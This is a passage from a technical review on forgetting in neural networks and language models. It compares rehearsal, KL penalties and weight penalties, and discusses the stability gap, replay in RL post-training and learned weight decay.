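The source of the answers made little difference. In the Llama experiments, the best average accuracy was 72% with the student's answers and 73% with the teacher's. At the lower learning rate, average performance on seven older tests changed by at most 1.3 points, regardless of the source of the answers or the direction of the KL divergence. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Across a wider range of learning rates on the arithmetic puzzles, training on the teacher's answers caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every matched comparison.

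With forward KL, the lower rate prevented most of the forgetting and had almost no effect on accuracy, which stayed between 71% and 73% across all conditions. With reverse KL, accuracy ranged from 35% to 72%. The gradients explain this difference. The forward KL gradient is the usual difference between predicted and target probabilities, so it corrects any disagreement. The reverse KL gradient is multiplied by the student's own probability, so it nearly vanishes for good answers that the student hardly ever gives.

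On-policy answers did help in other ways. Students trained on them did better on harder arithmetic puzzles, although this lead did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. In another test, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students mostly kept answering in English when they trained on their own answers with reverse KL, but switched almost completely to Spanish under the other combinations. On-policy training can therefore prevent some unwanted changes in behaviour that accuracy tests would miss.

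The students had at most 1.5 billion weights, and most of the answers were short. With longer mathematical answers, on-policy training with reverse KL gave the highest accuracy at the lower rate, but that experiment had only one run per condition.

### Where the results agree and conflict

The distillation results are compatible with the lemma about filtered answers. In 1–0 Reinforce, the model's own correct answers form the target, so sampling from the model brings the target closer to the model. In distillation, the target is the teacher's probabilities, regardless of which model writes the answers. Piskorz and colleagues therefore show that training on a model's own answers does not in itself protect against forgetting, but they do not test the effect of rewarding those answers. The same distinction explains how SDPO can cause more forgetting than GRPO when both are on-policy.

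Familiarity with the new task could explain why GRPO preserved old abilities over four text tasks in *Denser ≠ Better* but not over the five image tasks of Luo and colleagues. A model that already solves some of the problems can improve by producing its good answers more often, but if it rarely solves any, its own samples give little guidance on the behaviour it has to learn. However, the two studies also used different models and training data, and neither varied familiarity alone. Some of the disagreement also comes from averaging, since *CFA* found large losses on individual tests in models whose average scores looked safe.

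The role of the learning rate is still disputed. A lower rate for reinforcement learning could account for much of the gap that Lai and colleagues found, but Shenfeld and colleagues tried similar ranges for both methods, 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT and 0.00001 to 0.00005 for reinforcement learning. In models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, they still found that SFT could reach high accuracy on chemistry questions only with substantial forgetting. Yet Joshi and colleagues made a large gain on chemistry questions with SFT alone, and with very little forgetting, by tuning the learning rate and batch size. Differences in batch size, training answers and the choice of older tests might explain the contradiction, but nobody has shown which does.

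## Comparison with rehearsal and the cost to new learning

Rehearsal mixes old examples, stored or generated, into the training on new ones. It sets no limit on how far the weights or outputs may move. If an update makes the model wrong on an old example, the error shows up when that example returns, and later updates correct it. Minimal-change methods try to prevent such errors, usually with little or no old data.

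### Both approaches on the same tests

In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues compared both kinds of method on networks of similar design. They used Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, which has ten tasks of ten classes each. The table gives final accuracy in task-, domain- and class-incremental tests. EWC and SI penalise changes to important weights.

| Method | MNIST: task | MNIST: domain | MNIST: class | CIFAR-100: task | CIFAR-100: domain | CIFAR-100: class |
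|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| SI | 99.2% | 66.9% | 21.2% | 74.8% | 22.6% | 8.1% |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 78.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| A-GEM (100 stored examples per class) | 98.5% | 87.7% | 65.1% | 73.3% | 20.5% | 20.4% |
| Rehearsal (100 stored examples per class) | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
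| Mixed training | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

When the network was given the task's identity, the minimal-change methods did about as well as rehearsal, and Learning without Forgetting did slightly better. The weight penalties helped only a little in domain-incremental tests and hardly at all in class-incremental tests.

A-GEM, a version of gradient episodic memory that needs less computation, uses its stored examples only to constrain updates for the new task. Rehearsal trains on those examples directly, and it did better in every column with the same memory. One likely reason is that a constraint only prevents further forgetting, while rehearsal keeps training the network to distinguish old classes from new ones.

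The rehearsal memory held a hundred examples per class, which is less than 2% of the MNIST training set but a fifth of CIFAR-100's. Even with this larger share, rehearsal scored 12 points below mixed training on class-incremental CIFAR-100.

Recent results give a similar ranking. In *SPARS* (2026), published in October, rehearsal methods did best on CIFAR-10 and second best on Tiny-ImageNet, with penalty methods well behind on both. Liu and Chang call their improved version of EWC competitive among class-incremental methods that store no examples, but don't present it as the best of them. Rehearsal doesn't always score highest. *Continual learning of multiple cognitive functions with a brain-inspired temporal development mechanism*, from January 2026, reports 87.1% on ten-task Split CIFAR-100 for a new method and 84.2% for DER++, which combines rehearsal with a penalty on output change. Both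 scores are above even the mixed-training figures in the table, so the paper's set-up is not comparable with the table's.

### Telling apart classes never seen together

A network that learns the digits 0 and 1, and later 2 and 3, is never trained to tell a 1 from a 2, but a class-incremental test requires it to. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, prove that protecting old weights cannot guarantee this ability.

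A linear classifier has two weights for each class and picks the class with the highest score. On the first task it learns the weights (−1, 0) for class 0 and (1, 0) for class 1. These weights are then fully protected by being held fixed, while the second task adds (1, 2) for class 2 and (−1, 3) for class 3.

| Input | Right class | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
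| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

The classifier gets all four examples right when it is given the task and compares only two scores per row, but it gets all four wrong when it has to choose among all four classes.

The trainer could have corrected the last two rows during the second task, when the new examples and the old weights were both available. The first two rows are harder to correct because they depend on how the new classes score on old examples. The new classes have no weights during the first task, and the old examples are no longer available during the second. A projection method could keep the new weights at right angles to the old inputs, but the two old inputs here span the whole input space, so this would prevent any learning of the new classes.

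All four examples are classified correctly if the weights for each class are its own input scaled to length 1. Training on all four together can find such weights because it compares the classes directly, and rehearsal does the same with its stored examples.

A shared output layer also causes interference, because the class probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of a new class lowers those of the old ones. In the experiment by de Haan and colleagues, even a penalty based on the full Fisher matrix could not prevent this.

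A learner can compare classes from different tasks without rehearsal. One method in the 2022 comparison trains a separate generative model for each class and, at test time, picks the class whose model fits the input best. It scored 93.8% on the class-incremental digits and 46.8% on the photographs, well above rehearsal on both.

### The stability gap

Most of these scores were measured at the end of training, so they miss changes in accuracy along the way. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every training step. They found that, even with rehearsal, accuracy on old tasks drops sharply when a new task begins, then partly or fully recovers. They call this the stability gap.

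In one test, a network with rehearsal learned 100 classes of photographs in 20 tasks. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. But its lowest accuracy on each earlier task during training averaged only 0.5%, so at some point it had almost completely forgotten nearly all of them. Testing every 1,000 steps instead of every step made the forgetting look less severe, with an average low of 3.6%.

Accuracy on earlier tasks drops more when tasks differ more. On three tasks of rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 points. The average lowest accuracy on earlier tasks fell much further, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

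De Lange and colleagues attribute the gap to the relative sizes of the gradients. When a new task starts, the network already gets the old examples right, so they produce almost no gradient and the weight updates depend mostly on the new examples. The old examples counteract these updates only once the network's errors on them have grown.

The same thing happens in the first two-weight example, where the old input is (1, 1) and the new input is (1, 0). When full rehearsal takes tiny steps on the sum of both squared errors, the old output rises from 2 to about 2.55 before returning to 2. Raising the first weight and lowering the second by equal amounts would have kept it at 2 throughout.

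Minimal-change methods have the same weakness. A penalty on changes to the weights or outputs is zero until they change. De Lange and colleagues found the stability gap with EWC, SI and learning without forgetting. The gap was larger with gradient episodic memory than with rehearsal.

Adding more old data does not eliminate the stability gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* shows that the gap persists in a network trained on all the data from every task so far, and *Chunking* (2023) finds similar drops in performance when data arrive in batches with no change of task. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to agents that balance a pole. Each new task applied a different rotation to the agent's four input numbers, and the agent kept practising all the earlier tasks. All four algorithms they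 tested showed a substantial drop after at least one change of task. For two of them, every network on the straight line between the weights before and after learning a task did well on the first task, so the path that training took caused the drop.

*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* also sought a better optimization path by combining rehearsal with gradient projection. Its preregistered experiments showed no clear and consistent benefit.

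How much the gap matters depends on when people use the model. If a developer releases a model only after training, the main drawbacks are the computation spent on relearning and any old skill the model does not recover. If a robot learns while it works, a brief loss of an old skill can cause an accident, and a forgetting score measured at the end of each task would not reveal the loss.

### Forgetting within a single run of reinforcement learning

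Forgetting can occur even when the training questions never change. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (November 2026), Shen, Milani and colleagues studied language models that lost answers they had found earlier in the same reinforcement learning run. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question whose sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect, so the questions it learns from change as it improves, and so do the answers it trains on.

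They split each model's progress into two parts. Attained gain is the rise from the initial success rate on a question to the best rate so far, and unrecovered loss is the fall from that best rate to the current one, both averaged over questions. Net improvement is attained gain minus unrecovered loss, so a rising average can hide considerable forgetting.

To isolate the effect of the changing data, one experiment used the correct answers saved from reinforcement learning runs for supervised training, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six comparisons (12.4 points against 4.3 for a Llama model on programming). But it also produced higher attained gains, and in two comparisons it ended with the higher accuracy.

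To remedy this, they replay correct answers from earlier in the run, favouring questions the model had recently done badly on. The table compares standard reinforcement learning with replay. Coverage is the share of questions the model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

| Task and model | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: replay | Unrecovered loss: standard | Unrecovered loss: replay | Coverage: standard | Coverage: replay |
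|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4% | 96.6% | 5.7 | 2.4 | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8% | 58.6% | 0.2 | 1.7 | 31.8% | 59.4% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7% | 19.9% | 7.7 | 1.7 | 42.7% | 57.8% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 41.3% | 17.5 | 4.5 | 68.8% | 75.5% |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5% | 59.6% | 9.1 | 6.6 | 69.8% | 77.9% |

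Replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven of the eight combinations of task and model and raised coverage in all eight. The exception was letter arithmetic, where standard training stopped improving within 150 steps. The model forgot problems it had solved, stopped producing right answers to them and so had nothing left to learn from. Replay kept those answers available. Both versions took the same number of gradient steps, but replay used more data per step because it also trained on stored answers.

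Shen and colleagues also tested the usual minimal-change alternative, a KL penalty for departing from the original model. On mathematics, the penalty reduced the gains and still left more losses unrecovered than replay did. On programming, where the original models could already solve over 80% of the problems within 64 attempts, a strong penalty kept most of those problems solvable but sharply limited improvement. Staying close to the original model cannot protect what was learned during the run, because the original model predates it.

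The difference was largest at high learning rates. On mathematics, standard training collapsed at 0.000003 and 0.000006, and the KL penalty did not reliably prevent this. Replay remained stable at both rates. The model learned more and forgot less with replay at the higher rate than with the KL penalty at the lower rate.

### The cost of protecting old answers

Methods that preserve a model's old answers also preserve its mistakes. Van de Ven and colleagues' 2024 review lists correcting mistakes and biases among the main uses of continual learning. But an importance weight measures only how sensitive the old performance is to changes in a parameter, and a KL penalty towards the original model discourages changes to right and wrong outputs alike. With rehearsal, a trainer who finds a bad example can delete or relabel it. Evaluation can also penalise corrections, because a forgetting score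 based on outdated answers counts them as forgetting.

Protecting old answers can also make a network too rigid to learn, as happened with orthogonal gradient descent on Split MNIST. Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network becomes less able to learn anything new after long training on changing tasks. It can happen without any attempt to protect old answers.

### Deliberate forgetting

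Some researchers respond by making networks forget on purpose. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which gradually erases whatever new data do not reinforce. Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, add it to the unnormalised LMS rule and give each weight its own rate:

$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\lambda_i)\,w_i+\eta\,e\,x_i .$$

A weight with decay rate $\lambda_i$ retains information for about $1/\lambda_i$ steps. Unlike the LMS rule alone, the update with decay changes the weights even when the answer is already right, which violates the principle of minimal disturbance.

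FADE (forgetting through adaptive decay) learns decay rates during training. For each weight, it keeps a running estimate of how a change in the decay rate would have altered that weight. When the next error arrives, FADE uses this estimate to move the rate in the direction that would have reduced the error.

In one test, only 5 of 20 inputs mattered, and one of the 5 correct weights changed sign every 20 steps. FADE's decay rates settled at about 0.02 for the useful weights and 0.9 for the others. Its mean squared error was 1.65, compared with 2.73 for a single fixed rate and 3.63 without decay. Adapting each weight's step size instead of its decay rate gave an error of 1.49, and adapting both gave 1.25.

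In a harder test, a network classified handwritten characters from 47 classes while the labels were shuffled every 2,500 images, 2,000 times in all. FADE, applied only to the last layer, averaged 80.7% accuracy. The best earlier method, which caps the size of the weights, averaged 61.2%, and gradient descent without decay averaged 25.8%. But a well-chosen fixed decay rate on the last layer reached 80.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from applying decay only to that layer, while FADE mainly made the initial choice of rate matter less.

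These tests favour forgetting by design, because they score the network's prediction for each new example before the network learns from it and never test the old labels again. They show that old knowledge can obstruct new learning, but they don't show that FADE would keep knowledge that becomes useful again after a long absence.

### The limits of rehearsal

Sometimes old classes recur naturally in new tasks, which serves as rehearsal. Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained networks on hundreds of short tasks whose classes came back at random. Early on, each new task wiped out what the network had learned from the previous one. Over many tasks, overall accuracy on MNIST rose to the level of mixed training under most settings, without any stored examples. In the theory for linear models, random task order also reduces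 forgetting.

If old material does not recur in training, the trainer has to store it for rehearsal, which takes space and may be impossible for private data. *PACOL* (2023) gives these two problems as the reason researchers developed penalty methods. Rehearsal also adds computation. According to van de Ven and colleagues, though, a small number of old examples can be enough, because a network needs less practice to retain something than to learn it.

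For large language models, rehearsal can still be the more practical choice. *MSSR* (2026) argues that weight penalties need reliable importance estimates for billions of weights, whereas rehearsal only changes the training data. But most developers don't publish the original training data that rehearsal would reuse. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes an exception. Jupiter-N's base model, Nemotron 3 Super, has public post-training data, so the developers could mix some of the original examples with others that the unmodified model generated.

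Rehearsal protects only what the old examples represent. The method in *Replay on Demand* (2026) adds old text to the training data when the model's loss on that text rises above its original level. This reduced forgetting on separate tests of ability, but the method cannot detect when the model forgets a skill that the old text does not exercise.

### Rehearsing the model's own text

A language model can generate its own substitute for missing training data. Earlier attempts with images relied on a separate generator, which often failed. In the 2022 comparison, replaying generated photographs scored only 9.7% in the class-incremental test. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead let a language model write freely and used the text it produced as old examples. While the model trains on new material, a forward KL penalty keeps its predictions on this text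 close to those it made before the new training.

This hybrid method uses rehearsal to supply the inputs and a penalty to apply the minimal disturbance principle to the model's outputs on them. It also avoids the main weakness of measuring output change on the new task, which is that this change may reveal little about old behaviour.

Marek and colleagues tested the KL penalty on a model of 205 million weights that they had pretrained on general text and then trained on mathematics. The model forgot less with the penalty than with any other method they tried, and self-generated text worked as well as the real pretraining data. With low-rank adaptation, the model learned less and forgot more than with standard fine-tuning.

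Marek and colleagues then trained a small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The model's original training data are not public, so in their place they used either text the model had generated or the training data of another model, OLMo 3. With the KL penalty, both almost eliminated forgetting. With ordinary rehearsal, which trains the model to predict the old text itself, the OLMo data caused more forgetting than using no old data. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn a second new kind of text. The KL penalty avoids this because it only trains the model to keep predicting that text as it did before.

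Rehearsal also allowed high learning rates without much forgetting, so the model reached the same performance on new material in far fewer steps.

The remaining limit was the model's capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained two copies of a model with 6 million weights, mostly on English, and then taught both Spanish with the KL penalty. The copy pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had been pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight and had little spare capacity, so every improvement in Spanish made its English somewhat worse.
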